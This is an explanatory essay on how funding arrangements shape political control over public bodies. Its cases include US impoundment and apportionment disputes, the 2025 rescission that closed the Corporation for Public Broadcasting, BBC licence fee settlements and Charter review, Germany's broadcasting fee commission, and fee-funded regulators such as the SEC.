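Some of the president's allies make a much broader claim than OMB's reading of the 45-day rule. While campaigning in 2023, Trump announced that he would challenge the legal limits on impoundment. Mark Paoletta, who became OMB's general counsel in 2025, set out the constitutional case with two co-authors in a 2024 paper for the Center for Renewing America, a research group that Vought founded.

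Defenders of the president's power to withhold appropriated money argue that an appropriation sets only a maximum. The Constitution forbids the president to spend without an appropriation, but in their view it does not oblige him to spend the full amount. They regard spending as part of carrying out the law, which the Constitution assigns to the president, so they argue that Congress may not force him to waste money when he can do the job for less. They conclude that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is unconstitutional.

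They also rely on history, especially Thomas Jefferson's example. In 1803 he told Congress that he had not spent $50,000 meant for gunboats on the Mississippi because relations there had become peaceful. Many later presidents also left money unspent, and Congress often accepted it.

Congress had authorised Jefferson to buy up to fifteen gunboats for up to $50,000, so the law already allowed him to wait. The case therefore does not show that he could have refused if Congress had ordered him to buy them.

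Congress had directed the postmaster general to credit some mail contractors with money they were owed, but he withheld part of it. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court upheld an order to credit the full amount and rejected the idea that the president's duty to see the laws carried out includes a power to forbid officials from carrying them out.

The Justice Department's own lawyers have also doubted a general power to impound. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, wrote in a 1969 department memorandum that neither reason nor precedent supported one. He found it strange to argue that the executive's duty to carry out laws allows it to decline to do so. He left more room for the president in defence and foreign affairs, where the Supreme Court was also most receptive to the president's position in 2025.

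The constitutional text also counts against the claim. A president who dislikes part of a spending bill can veto only the whole bill, and Congress can override the veto. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents sign a bill and then cancel individual items in it. GAO thinks pocket rescissions would have the same effect. The administration answers that it repeals nothing because the money lapses by operation of law, but the money lapses only because the president has withheld it.

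The case for discretion is therefore reasonable when Congress has set a maximum or a project costs less than expected, but much weaker when Congress has ordered the spending and the president simply disagrees, as Nixon did over the sewage grants.

### The budget office and independent agencies

OMB can also control an agency's money without asking Congress to cancel any of it, because agencies generally may not commit money until OMB releases it through apportionment. According to fedbudgetguy's log, *Science* reported in March 2026 that OMB was using apportionment to slow funding for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that OMB was violating the law that requires it to publish its apportionments. OMB had also refused to give GAO the apportionment data needed to check how much money the administration was withholding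 under its earlier 2025 request.

On 18 February 2025 Trump extended this kind of control to independent regulatory agencies, such as the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission. Executive Order 14215 requires them to send significant draft regulations to the White House for review. It also requires OMB's director to compare their spending with the president's priorities and adjust their apportionments accordingly. An adjustment may bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity, as long as the restriction is consistent with other law.

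OMB was apportioning money to many of these agencies before the order, but the order openly makes apportionment a way to enforce the president's policies. Adjusting an apportionment for this purpose works much like a rider, except that the president can do it without a vote, and it does not depend on his power to dismiss anyone. Members of a commission may keep their seats and vote for an investigation, but they cannot hire experts for it if OMB has barred the spending. The 1974 act still prohibits the president from withholding money merely to block a policy that Congress has funded, though an agency would need someone willing to enforce that limit.

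Congress can exempt an agency from this control even if it funds the agency every year. By law, the US International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports, apportions its own appropriation, as the courts and Congress's own agencies do. The federal centre that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department and has no such protection, so OMB could slow its work without changing its budget.

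Bodies that oversee the executive are especially exposed to pocket rescissions. In *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026), the Cato Institute warns that a president could use them against inspectors general, whose offices cost about $4 billion a year. It lists GAO as another possible target, but GAO is safer because OMB does not apportion its money.

### Whether apportionment reaches self-funded bodies

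An agency that earns its own income is still subject to apportionment by OMB unless Congress has exempted it. GAO treats a law that lets an agency collect and spend fees as an appropriation, so the usual apportionment rules apply.

Congress has kept the money of several financial regulators outside apportionment. The Dodd-Frank Act provides that the money the CFPB draws from the Federal Reserve is not subject to apportionment. A similar clause covers the fees that national banks pay to their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Federal law also provides that the charges the Federal Reserve's board collects from the reserve banks are not government funds or appropriated money. Executive Order 14215 exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, although OMB has no appropriation to apportion for that supervision.

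These exemptions complicate the 2012 *Harvard Law Review* note's argument that self-funding shifts power to the president, because he also loses the control that OMB gives him over the agency's money.

Another limit on pocket rescissions is that they work only on money that is about to expire. Congress sometimes provides a fixed sum that stays available until the agency has spent it. The president can still try to withhold such money, but he cannot make it lapse by waiting until 30 September, so courts and Congress have time to respond.

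These safeguards do not protect an agency from its own head. Vought, who runs OMB, refused to request money from the Federal Reserve while also serving as acting director of the CFPB, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

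## Advance appropriations and the end of federal money for US public broadcasting

A legislature can reduce its yearly control over a public body by approving its funding in advance. From 1975 the US Congress did this for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to local radio and television stations. In July 2025 Congress cancelled CPB's funding for the next two years before CPB had received any of it, and CPB closed.

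### Money that Congress votes early

An advance appropriation first becomes available at least one fiscal year after the year that the spending act covers. For example, the act for fiscal year 2019 gave CPB $445 million for fiscal year 2021. An agency can usually start spending multi-year money immediately and has more than one year to finish. The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* explains that only the starting date makes an appropriation an advance. The money may then remain available for one year, several years or indefinitely.

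Congress first used advance appropriations in 1962, for airport construction grants. It now uses them mostly for programmes where a gap in funding would hurt many people, such as veterans' hospitals and rent subsidies, and it usually votes the money one year ahead. A programme with an advance for the full year has its money when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, even if Congress is late with the regular appropriations bills.

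An advance appropriation does not bind Congress. For instance, Congress promised $4 billion for rent subsidies from October 2011, but then took back $650 million in the spending act for that year.

### Why public broadcasting got two years

In 1967 a commission created by the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, recommended a national body to support public television, funded by a tax on the sale of television sets. The tax would have provided a predictable income outside the annual budget. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) that year but rejected the tax and funded CPB through annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025).

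Congress also protected CPB by making it a private non-profit corporation and forbidding federal officials to direct or control it or the stations it supported. The president chose its nine directors with the Senate's consent, but no more than five could belong to one party. CPB could not run stations, and a formula in the law required it to pass on 89 per cent of its appropriation as grants to stations and programme makers.

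These rules did not protect CPB's budget. In June 1972 President Nixon vetoed a bill that would have authorised two years of funding, and complained that CPB had become too centralised. The following year CPB agreed to give local stations larger grants and more say over programmes, in response to concerns about political bias.

President Ford's administration later proposed to give CPB five years of money at a time. According to CPB's history of the arrangement, the appropriations committees accepted the reasons for early funding but objected to providing the money through an authorisation bill. In 1975, Congress settled on two years. A House committee report said that early funding would reduce both the risk and the appearance of "undue interference with and control of public broadcasting".

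The arrangement also helped producers of major documentary series, which can take several years to make, and let stations use a firm federal commitment to attract other donors. CPB says stations raised more than six dollars elsewhere for each dollar that Congress provided.

The delay also limited what a legislator angered by a programme could do. In the 2023 budget round, a legislator could try to cut the money for 2025, but Congress had already provided for 2023 and 2024. A House election would normally take place before the cut took effect.

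Presidents tried to cancel these advances before 2025. George W. Bush asked Congress to take back part of CPB's money for every year from 2006 to 2010, starting with $10 million and ending with $220 million. In his first term, President Trump proposed to cancel $415 million of the $445 million for 2021 and $437 million of the $465 million for 2022, according to U.S. government budget tables. Congress left the money in place both times. It also kept voting new money for CPB, so these episodes show that CPB had enough support in Congress, but not that the two-year lead would have protected it without that support.

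### From the executive order to the closure

In March 2025 Congress passed a spending law that gave CPB $535 million for fiscal year 2027, the same amount it had already provided for 2026. Later that month a House subcommittee questioned the heads of National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) about alleged liberal bias. NPR produces and distributes radio programmes, and PBS distributes television programmes.

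In April the White House tried to dismiss three of CPB's directors. Four of the nine seats were already vacant, so the dismissals would have left two directors. CPB sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove them and that he wanted to stop the board from reaching a quorum.

On 1 May Trump ordered CPB and all federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS. He also told CPB to prevent local stations from spending CPB grants on NPR and PBS programmes. CPB replied that it was not a federal agency and did not have to obey. The next day the Department of Education ended a grant for children's television. NPR and PBS, each joined by local stations, sued over the order later that month.

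On 3 June 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel the money itself. His request covered $9.4 billion, mostly for foreign aid, and included all of CPB's $1.07 billion for 2026 and 2027. The House approved the *Rescissions Act of 2025* on 12 June by 214 votes to 212. The Senate passed an amended version on 17 July by 51 to 48.

The House accepted the Senate's changes by 216 to 213 just after midnight on the last day of the 45-day period. Two Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick and Mike Turner, joined the Democrats in voting no, according to Communications Daily's *House Again Approves CPB Funding Rescission; Advocates Predict Dire Consequences* (2025). Trump signed the bill on 24 July.

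CPB still hoped for money from the regular 2026 spending bill, but the Senate's appropriators included none. On 1 August CPB announced that it would close. Its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the corporation instead of keeping it dormant. In a statement reprinted in Legal Reader's *CPB Board Votes to Dissolve Organization*, CPB argued that politicians could have misused a dormant corporation and that its staff and directors might have faced legal action.

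### Why 51 senators were enough

In practice, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority cannot force an end to debate. But the Impoundment Control Act limits Senate debate on rescission bills requested by the president to ten hours, after which a simple majority can pass them.

As a result, Congress can cancel money with fewer votes than it usually needs to provide it. The 48 senators who opposed the rescission could have blocked an ordinary bill. A party that needed the other side's votes to pass a spending deal could therefore cancel the parts it disliked a few months later without those votes. News From The States noted that the cancelled money came from bipartisan spending laws.

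Advance funding still made CPB harder to close than a body funded by annual appropriations, which either chamber can defund by not passing an appropriation. CPB's opponents needed the approval of both chambers and the president. The bill passed the House in June so narrowly that one supporter changing sides would have produced a tie and defeated it.

Without the rescission, CPB would have had money until 30 September 2027. The administration's 2026 budget request left out the usual advance appropriation for 2028, so Congress could also have ended the funding by doing nothing. The cut would then have taken effect only after the House election of November 2026, and a new Congress would have had almost nine months to restore the money.

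An advance appropriation can therefore keep a public body funded through a late budget or a year in which one chamber turns against it. It offers little protection when one party controls both chambers and the presidency and can keep its members voting together.

### The case for the rescission and the broadcasters' reply

Many supporters of the rescission argued that public broadcasting no longer needed federal money. Congress had created CPB when viewers had few channels, but Americans now have a vast range of news and educational material, much of it online. Some also pointed to the budget deficit. A 2024 House Budget Committee report had argued that CPB and similar cultural bodies should find private patrons.

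Others objected to what the stations broadcast. The White House accused NPR and PBS of spreading "radical, woke propaganda", and many Republicans said taxpayers should not have to fund it. The law that created CPB required objectivity and balance in programmes on controversial subjects. Legislators who believed that public broadcasters had violated that requirement could reasonably claim a right to stop funding them.

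NPR and PBS denied that they were biased. Their defenders said local stations choose their own programmes and that cutting off CPB would mostly hurt those stations. NPR's chief executive said NPR received about $11 million a year directly from the federal government, out of a budget of about $300 million. Supporters also said public stations carry emergency warnings and serve places where internet access is poor or expensive.

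The argument about media choice would apply whatever the stations broadcast. The argument about bias is harder to reconcile with the 1975 arrangement, which Congress adopted to keep the government from using money to influence programmes. Supporters of the rescission used both arguments, so the votes alone do not show which one persuaded Congress.

### Court rulings and the stations in 2026

On 31 March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that Trump's executive order cutting off funding for NPR and PBS violated the First Amendment. He wrote that the government may not use the power of the purse "to punish or suppress disfavored expression", and he permanently blocked federal agencies from enforcing the order. The White House said it expected to win in the end and that the broadcasters had no right to taxpayers' money, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump's directive cutting off funding for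 NPR and PBS violates*.

The ruling did not restore CPB's money. Moss treated the part of the order that concerned CPB as moot because the corporation had voted to dissolve, according to TheWrap's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Executive Order Defunding NPR, PBS*. The decision also left Congress's rescission untouched, according to *Trump executive order targeting NPR, PBS is unconstitutional, judge rules* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had supported NPR's lawsuit. A later Congress can fund public broadcasting again only by passing a new appropriation. Congress has already provided some money, through the Bureau of Indian Affairs, for stations that serve tribal audiences. The president has proposed no money for public stations in 2027, according to *President's FY 2027 Budget* from the campaign group Protect My Public Media.

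NPR's public editor McBride (2026), in *One year ago Congress killed the CPB*, put the lost federal money at about 16 per cent of the whole system's annual $3.2 billion. The average station depended less on CPB, whose station grants made up 10.6 per cent of public television revenue and 6.0 per cent of public radio revenue in fiscal year 2024. However, some small stations lost half of their income.

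The stations and networks have laid off more than 500 people since the rescission, according to a count cited in Folkenflik's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (2026). PBS cut 15 per cent of its workforce. NPR cut the staff who make its programmes by about 4 per cent, mainly because it had lowered the fees it charges stations.

But donations rose sharply. South Dakota's public broadcaster lost $2.3 million and dismissed seven of its 11 journalists, then raised a record $8 million and rehired one. KSUT, a rural station in Colorado that had received a fifth of its money from the federal government, made no cuts. WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost nearly half of its budget because the state ended its funding too. It laid off a fifth of its staff, but its members gave about 40 per cent more than usual, and it expects a surplus this year.

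Folkenflik notes that this seems to support conservative critics' argument that people who value public media could pay for it themselves. The evidence covers only one year, though, and much of it comes from station managers speaking to NPR's own journalists. The head of KCRW in Los Angeles says donations are already falling back towards their old level. McBride reports that the increase in donations came disproportionately from large donors in big cities, while small and medium-sized gifts have declined. A fund set up by large foundations has given $26 million to 74 organisations that were at risk of closing.

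Many stations also depend on state governments and universities, which can attach their own conditions. South Dakota's broadcaster had promised to keep showing full legislative sessions, as well as school sports and arts competitions, in order to keep its state funding, so the newsroom was the main place left to cut. Some other states now pay only for emergency broadcasting equipment, so stations there have reduced their news coverage.

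Private donations do not always solve this problem, because a station's owner may control how the station spends them. In Florida, Pensacola State College stopped showing PBS programmes on its television station in July 2026. The station's fundraising foundation is suing the college for access to $5 million that the foundation wanted to spend on PBS fees.

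## The BBC licence fee and the government's power over its level

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) gets most of its money from the licence fee, a charge that households owe every year unless the law changes. This protects it from the sudden loss of funding that closed the American Corporation for Public Broadcasting. But ministers set the fee, and three times since 2010 they have used a new settlement to freeze it or to give the BBC expensive new duties.

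### From the household to the BBC

A household needs a television licence to watch or record live television on any channel, or to watch programmes on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. The licence costs £180 a year. A household that watches only live commercial channels must therefore pay for the BBC, while one that watches only films on Netflix does not need a licence.

The licence fee raised £3.8 billion in 2024/25, according to the UK government's consultation paper *BBC Charter Review 2025*. The BBC's commercial businesses took in £2.2 billion that year but passed only £161 million to its public services. Ministers have also directed part of the fee to other purposes. S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster, gets all its public money from the fee, about £100 million in 2026/27, according to the UK government's *Cost of TV licence fee set for 2026/27*.

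The Culture Secretary sets the fee by regulation, with the Treasury's consent. Parliament can reject the regulation but does not have to approve it. The BBC collects the fee on the state's behalf and pays it into the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account. The culture department then pays the BBC a matching grant, which Parliament approves each year. Because the receipts are public revenue, the BBC reports them to the House of Commons in a separate account, the *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026).

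MPs do not bargain over that last step, although it looks like an annual appropriation, because the government has agreed to pass the licence money on. Instead, ministers and the BBC negotiate the level of the fee.

### The Charter and the settlement

The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants on the advice of ministers. The Charter defines the BBC's purposes and how the BBC governs itself. The current one runs from 2017 to 31 December 2027. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government chose an eleven-year term, with a review halfway through, to keep renewal away from the five-year cycle of parliaments.

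The government sets the licence fee through settlements that are separate from the BBC's Charter and, under the current Charter, last five or six years. It can therefore change the BBC's income partway through a Charter, as it did in 2010. The current settlement and Charter both expire at the end of 2027, so ministers are deciding on the BBC's funding, duties and legal existence together.

Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the BBC would cease to exist without a new Charter. The licence fee, however, would stay the same in cash terms if no new fee regulation were made. Inflation would then reduce its real value, by about 14 per cent over five years at an inflation rate of 3 per cent.

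A minister can therefore shrink the BBC by not raising the fee, without asking Parliament to cut anything. To prevent this, the BBC's supporters have to persuade a minister whose government also writes the next Charter. In the United States, by contrast, an agency's opponents have to pass a law to reduce its standing funding.

### Three settlements

In October 2010, while preparing large spending cuts, the new coalition government asked the BBC to pay for free licences for people over 75. These cost the state more than £550 million a year. The BBC resisted, and within days the two sides agreed a different package. The government froze the fee at £145.50 until 2017. The BBC took over the cost of its World Service, which broadcasts abroad, and most of the cost of S4C. It also had to contribute to rural broadband and local television. These obligations cost the BBC about £340 million a year.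 The BBC put the real-terms cut at 16 per cent.

The World Service depended on a government grant until April 2014, when its whole cost moved to the licence fee under the 2010 deal. Since 2016 the government has again paid part of it. The BBC has therefore had to bargain with ministers over both the licence fee and the government's contribution.

In July 2015, after an election, the government again proposed that the BBC pay for the free licences. This time the BBC agreed, after about a week of talks. In return, the government promised to raise the fee with inflation, phase out the broadband payments and require a licence for watching BBC programmes on iPlayer. It withdrew its own payments for the free licences in stages from 2018. The BBC's director-general said the deal would keep the corporation's income roughly flat in cash terms, which meant a fall after inflation.

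The BBC also took on the decision about who should keep a free licence. It estimated that free licences for everyone over 75 would cost about £745 million a year, close to a fifth of its budget. From August 2020 it limited them to households receiving pension credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. The BBC had to announce this unpopular change, although ministers had made the saving in 2015.

The third negotiation took longer, from November 2020 to January 2022. The government froze the fee at £159 for two years and promised to raise it in line with inflation after that until the end of 2027. The BBC said the freeze would leave it £285 million a year short by the end of the period. Inflation then rose above 11 per cent in 2022, which made the freeze much more severe. When it ended in 2024, ministers raised the fee by 6.7 per cent, the inflation rate for the previous September. The BBC had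 expected roughly 9 per cent, the average rate over the year. The government could therefore still reduce the BBC's income by choosing which inflation figure to use.

The National Audit Office, the state auditor, calculated that licence income fell by 26 per cent in real terms between 2016/17 and 2025/26, according to Lupa.cz's *Británie zvažuje televizní poplatky i pro diváky Netflixu*. Ministers did not cause all of this fall. Matt Brittin, the BBC's director-general, told MPs that about 40 per cent of the income lost over the past decade was lost because households stopped paying.

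These deals show that ministers can squeeze the BBC's funding, but do not prove that they did so to influence its reporting. The coalition was cutting most public spending in 2010, and household bills were rising quickly in 2022. A politician can reasonably refuse to raise a flat charge that costs a poor household as much as a rich one. But the BBC cannot easily tell such a decision from a punishment, and it must negotiate with the same politicians its journalists cover.

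### The Charter review in 2026

The number of licences fell from 26.2 million in 2017/18 to 23.8 million by late 2025. Some households no longer watch anything that requires a licence, and others evade the fee. The share of households that need a licence but do not have one has doubled since 2015, to more than 12 per cent. According to evidence at Nandy's committee hearing, 94 per cent of adults use the BBC but only 80 per cent of households pay for it.

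In its December 2025 consultation, the government said it wanted to keep and reform the licence fee. It ruled out funding the BBC through general taxation, a new tax on every household or a levy on streaming companies. *A blueprint for permanent decline*, by the Media Reform Coalition, which campaigns on media ownership, criticised the government for rejecting every other form of public funding before asking the public.

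The government also wants ministers to keep setting the fee for several years at a time. It proposes spelling out the procedure and the financial evidence that the BBC must supply. This would make a hostile settlement more visible, but ministers could still impose one.

The MP Rupa Huq suggested that an independent body should set the fee, in case a future government was hostile to the BBC. Nandy was cautious, saying that elected politicians should answer for a fee the public had to pay by law. She thought an independent body could examine the BBC's finances, but that the final decision was political. Huq's concern is a real one because Reform UK's leader, Nigel Farage, wants to abolish the fee.

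Nandy wants a permanent Charter, so that the BBC's existence no longer depends on renewal every ten years or so. Governments would still renegotiate its duties, structure and funding each decade. The Conservative MP Damian Hinds objected that the BBC could not exist without money, and Nandy conceded that a future government could still do it enormous damage. A permanent Charter would prevent a government from closing the BBC by letting the Charter expire, but would not prevent it from freezing the licence fee.

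The committee backed a permanent Charter in October 2026. In its report, quoted in Cooper-Fiske's *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*, it said that the government should not have ruled out a household levy entirely. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee addressed the practice of giving the BBC new duties without money to fund them. It said in *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026) that new responsibilities must come with adequate funding or an open admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere.

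By early December 2026 ministers were considering extending the fee to households that use streaming services such as Netflix. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimated that this could give the BBC an additional £1.6 billion if the fee stayed at its current price (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). But LBC's *Burnham 'considering £30 cut to BBC licence fee'* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was considering a cut to £150 to make the change more acceptable. On these figures, the cut would reduce the BBC's gain to roughly £700 million a year.

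More than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the plan by 1 December, according to Hibbs (2026) in *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*. The US State Department complained that the plan could discriminate against American companies, according to LBC's *White House 'concerned' by proposal to extend BBC licence fee*. Burnham said he had not decided, and the government expected to publish its proposals before Christmas.

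### Germany's independent commission

Germany charges almost every household a monthly contribution for public broadcasting, whether or not it owns a television. The sixteen states are responsible for broadcasting and set the amount together. An independent commission of experts, the KEF, advises them.

The broadcasters tell the commission how much money they think they need. The commission checks whether their plans fit their legal duties and whether they could do the work more cheaply, then recommends an amount. The state premiers write this amount into a treaty, which all sixteen state parliaments must approve.

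Each parliament therefore has a formal veto, but the Federal Constitutional Court has restricted its use. In 1994 the court held that the states may not use the contribution to influence programmes, because the constitution guarantees broadcasting freedom. They may depart from the recommendation only for narrow reasons, such as the burden on households, and must give their reasons. In 2007 the court found that the states did not have adequate grounds for granting less than the commission had recommended.

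The court went further in 2021. The commission had recommended raising the monthly contribution from €17.50 to €18.36. Fifteen states agreed, but Saxony-Anhalt withdrew its bill before a vote, which blocked the increase everywhere. The court ruled that this violated broadcasting freedom and ordered the higher amount to take effect without the state's consent.

Legislators who think public broadcasting is too large can still pass a law reducing its duties. Unlike British ministers, they are not allowed to withhold money while leaving its duties unchanged. They therefore keep democratic control over the broadcasters' purpose but find it harder to punish them for a particular programme.

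Enforcement can be slow, though. The commission recommended raising the fee again, to €18.94, from January 2025. The states did not adopt the increase on time, and the broadcasters went back to court.

Britain could copy the commission more easily than the court. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a government with a majority could ignore a commission or abolish it. An independent recommendation would still let voters see how far a minister had departed from it. It would also stop deals like those of 2010 and 2015, which the government and the BBC made in days with no public assessment of what the BBC needed.

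### Taxation and subscription

Countries that gave up licence fees have replaced them with state grants, earmarked income taxes or charges on premises, according to Enders Analysis' *BBC Charter Review*. The firm found none that relied on subscription or advertising alone. It considers Germany's change a success that took years of deliberation, and cites Italy and France as warnings about insecure funding.

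| Arrangement | Where does the money come from? | Who sets the amount? | Who can stop or reduce it? | Who keeps a surplus? | Who inspects the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC licence fee | Households that watch live television or iPlayer | Ministers, for several years | Ministers, by freezing the fee; Parliament, by repeal; households, by giving up television | The BBC | National Audit Office |
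| German contribution | Almost all households | The states, on the commission's recommendation | The states, within limits that the court enforces | The broadcasters, but the commission counts it against later needs | The commission and state auditors |
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Government and parliament, usually every year | Government or parliament, in the budget | The treasury, unless the law lets the broadcaster keep it | State auditor |
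| Subscription | Viewers who choose to pay | The broadcaster and its market | Customers, by cancelling | The broadcaster | Company auditors, and the state auditor if the law provides |

Funding the BBC from general taxation would end prosecutions for not paying the licence fee, in which about three quarters of defendants are women. Richer people could also be charged more. Nandy rejected the idea because of the risk of political interference, since the BBC would compete with hospitals and schools for money in every budget. But ministers already control the licence fee, so the difference from the present system is smaller than this suggests. A tax-funded broadcaster with a ten-year settlement written into law might be safer than one whose fee a minister can freeze.

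Subscription would remove the government's control over the level of the BBC's funding, but the BBC would have to please the people most willing to pay. Children's programmes, local radio and the World Service would probably suffer, and people who could not afford a subscription would lose access. The government is considering a partial subscription, in which viewers would pay extra for older programmes. A hostile government could respond to any such income by freezing the licence fee for longer.

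### Research on funding and independence

Comparative studies do not show that one form of funding reliably protects broadcasters from politicians. In *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters*, Hanretty (2010) compared 36 broadcasters using a method from research on central banks, measuring how often their chief executives left office and how often they did so soon after a change of government. Broadcasters with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent on this measure.

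The method cannot detect financial pressure. A chief executive who accepts a bad settlement and keeps the job looks independent. The BBC's directors-general stayed on after the deals of 2010 and 2015, so neither deal would count as interference.

In *Funding Democracy*, Neff and Pickard (2021) compared the funding and legal protections of public media in 33 countries with ratings of each country's democracy. Countries with generous, secure funding and strong safeguards for broadcasters' independence tended to have healthier democracies. The study cannot show whether good public media strengthen democracy or whether stable democracies are more willing to fund them and respect their independence.

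Neither study isolates the effect of using a licence fee instead of a tax. Britain and Germany both charge households directly. However, a British minister can freeze the fee without giving a reason that a court would examine, while a German state that blocks an increase may have to defend its decision in the constitutional court.

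## Regulators paid by the firms they regulate

Many regulators fund themselves with fees from the companies they supervise. This spares taxpayers the cost of policing a profitable industry and can protect the regulator from annual budget disputes. But it also makes the regulator depend on money from companies that may want it to be weaker. How much influence those companies gain depends on who sets the fees and whether a company can avoid paying them.

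### Who controls the fees

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures Americans' bank deposits and runs on the premiums that banks pay. Congress gave it starting capital and lets it borrow from the Treasury, but does not vote on its yearly budget. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also spends the fees it collects without an annual vote by Congress. Setterlund, in *Contrasting Relationships of Financial and Banking Oversight Agencies*, recalls that some lawmakers objected when the FDIC proposed new rules on bank lending in poorer areas. They could criticise the agency, but it had no appropriation for them to cut.

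The SEC also charges its industry, but Congress decides each year how much it may collect. For fiscal year 2019 the limit was $1.674 billion. Once Congress sets the limit, the SEC has 30 days to publish a fee rate intended to raise that amount. In March 2019 it set the rate for most securities transactions at $20.70 per million dollars. If trading doubled, about half that rate would raise the same sum, so more trading lowers the rate without giving the SEC more money.

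Congress used its yearly budget vote to stop the SEC from making companies disclose their political spending. Setterlund, who worked for the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, considers the SEC almost completely self-funded and understates this power by describing Congress's remaining role as minor.

The government shutdown that began on 22 December 2018 showed how much Congress's vote on agency budgets matters. The FDIC operated as usual. The SEC could not collect new fees without Congress's permission, and it began sending staff home when its money ran out at midnight on 26 December. Under its shutdown plan, staff stopped processing filings, including those of companies that wanted to sell shares to the public for the first time. The taxpayer-funded Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) planned to keep only about 61 of its 673 employees at work.

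The SEC has a small reserve that Congress does not vote on. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets it set aside up to $50 million of registration fees a year in the reserve, which can hold at most $100 million, and exempts this money from apportionment. The full reserve would cover about three weeks of the SEC's 2019 budget. Even so, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish it, and the first Trump administration proposed abolishing it in three successive budgets. Jay Clayton, Trump's choice to lead the SEC, told Congress that the agency needed the reserve.

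Not every regulator wants to charge fees to the firms it regulates. For fiscal year 2019, the White House proposed to give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) $250 million from taxpayers and let it raise another $31.5 million from the industry. The CFTC's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, opposed the fees and asked Congress to appropriate the whole $281.5 million. Congress appropriated $268 million and did not authorize the fees. The year before, it had cut the agency's budget by $1 million, and by September 2018 the CFTC was offering some employees up to $25,000 to leave.

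### The case for self-funding the SEC

*Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission* (Seligman 2004), by a historian of the agency, makes the fullest argument for letting the SEC keep its fees. It starts from the fact that the SEC was short of staff while collecting far more from investors and companies than Congress let it spend. In 1993 the agency took in $517 million in fees and had a budget of $253 million. In 2001 it sent $2.06 billion to the Treasury, more than five times its budget.

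Between 1993 and 2000 the value of securities that companies registered for sale rose from $868 billion to $2.3 trillion. The SEC's budget grew by about half over the same period, but its staff grew by only 5 per cent, from 3,083 positions to 3,235. In 1993, two days after becoming chairman, Arthur Levitt told senators that the SEC could inspect some investment advisers only once every thirty years. He asked for almost 200 more examiners and did not get them that year.

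Seligman blames the budget process for this. The White House and Congress adjusted the SEC's budget at much the same pace as those of other agencies, although its workload depended on the stock market. He also thinks politicians lose interest in regulation when share prices are rising, which is when more staff could do most to deter fraud. The SEC's staff fell from 1,678 in 1941 to 667 in 1955, then roughly doubled by 1962. By his account, fraud increased after years of tight budgets in both the 1950s and the 1990s, and Congress paid for more staff only afterwards.

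The history is suggestive, but it does not show that annual appropriations caused the shortage. By Seligman's figures, the SEC's budget grew by an average of 19 per cent a year from 1989 to 1993 under the same process, during what he describes as a bull market lasting from 1981 to 1999. Congress could evidently pay for a larger SEC during a boom when it wanted to. Fraud also has other causes, and Seligman says the SEC was held back by small budgets and by weak appointments, which self-funding would not have improved.

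He proposed letting the SEC set its fees once or twice a year at whatever level covered its costs. The agency would keep a reserve for bad years and send Congress an audited financial statement, which legislators could base hearings on. Congress could still change the SEC's powers by passing a law.

The reserve matters because market fees can fall quickly. The SEC collected more than $2 billion in fees in each of 2000 and 2001, but just over $1 billion in 2002, the year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to a run of accounting scandals. An agency that had expanded to spend all its fees in the boom would have had to shrink just as the scandals broke. Under Seligman's plan, the agency could raise its fee rates instead, although companies would then pay more when they were earning less.

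Seligman took the Federal Reserve as his model and credited self-funding for its professionalism and resistance to political pressure. But the Federal Reserve earns most of its income from interest on government bonds, so even if self-funding explains its good record, that record is not evidence that a regulator can safely rely on fees from the companies it supervises.

In 1993 the House passed a bill that included self-funding for the SEC, but Senate budget rules and the opposition of some senators stopped it. Levitt had stressed that Congress would keep its oversight, but he later called the attempt naive and told Seligman that Congress would not give up control of the money. In July 2002, after the scandals, Congress authorised a 66 per cent increase in the SEC's budget but did not immediately appropriate the money.

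Congress was more generous to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which it created that year to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board is a private organisation under the SEC's supervision. It draws up its own budget, which the SEC approves. The money comes mostly from a charge on listed companies, so the audit firms that the board inspects are not its main source of income. Those firms can still lobby the SEC to reject a budget, but they cannot weaken the board just by refusing to pay it.

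### Whether fees buy leniency

The usual objection to industry fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay it. Seligman does not think the SEC was ever captured by its industry. He argues that theories of capture wrongly assume that all firms in an industry want the same thing, when much of a regulator's power comes from their disagreements. In 1937 and 1938, for example, the SEC forced the New York Stock Exchange to reorganise by helping a group of reformers inside the exchange.

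This is a good reply to the claim that industries always control their regulators, but it is weak evidence about how fees affect a regulator that keeps them. The SEC collected fees but was not free to spend them, so its staff could not protect their budget by pleasing the companies that paid.

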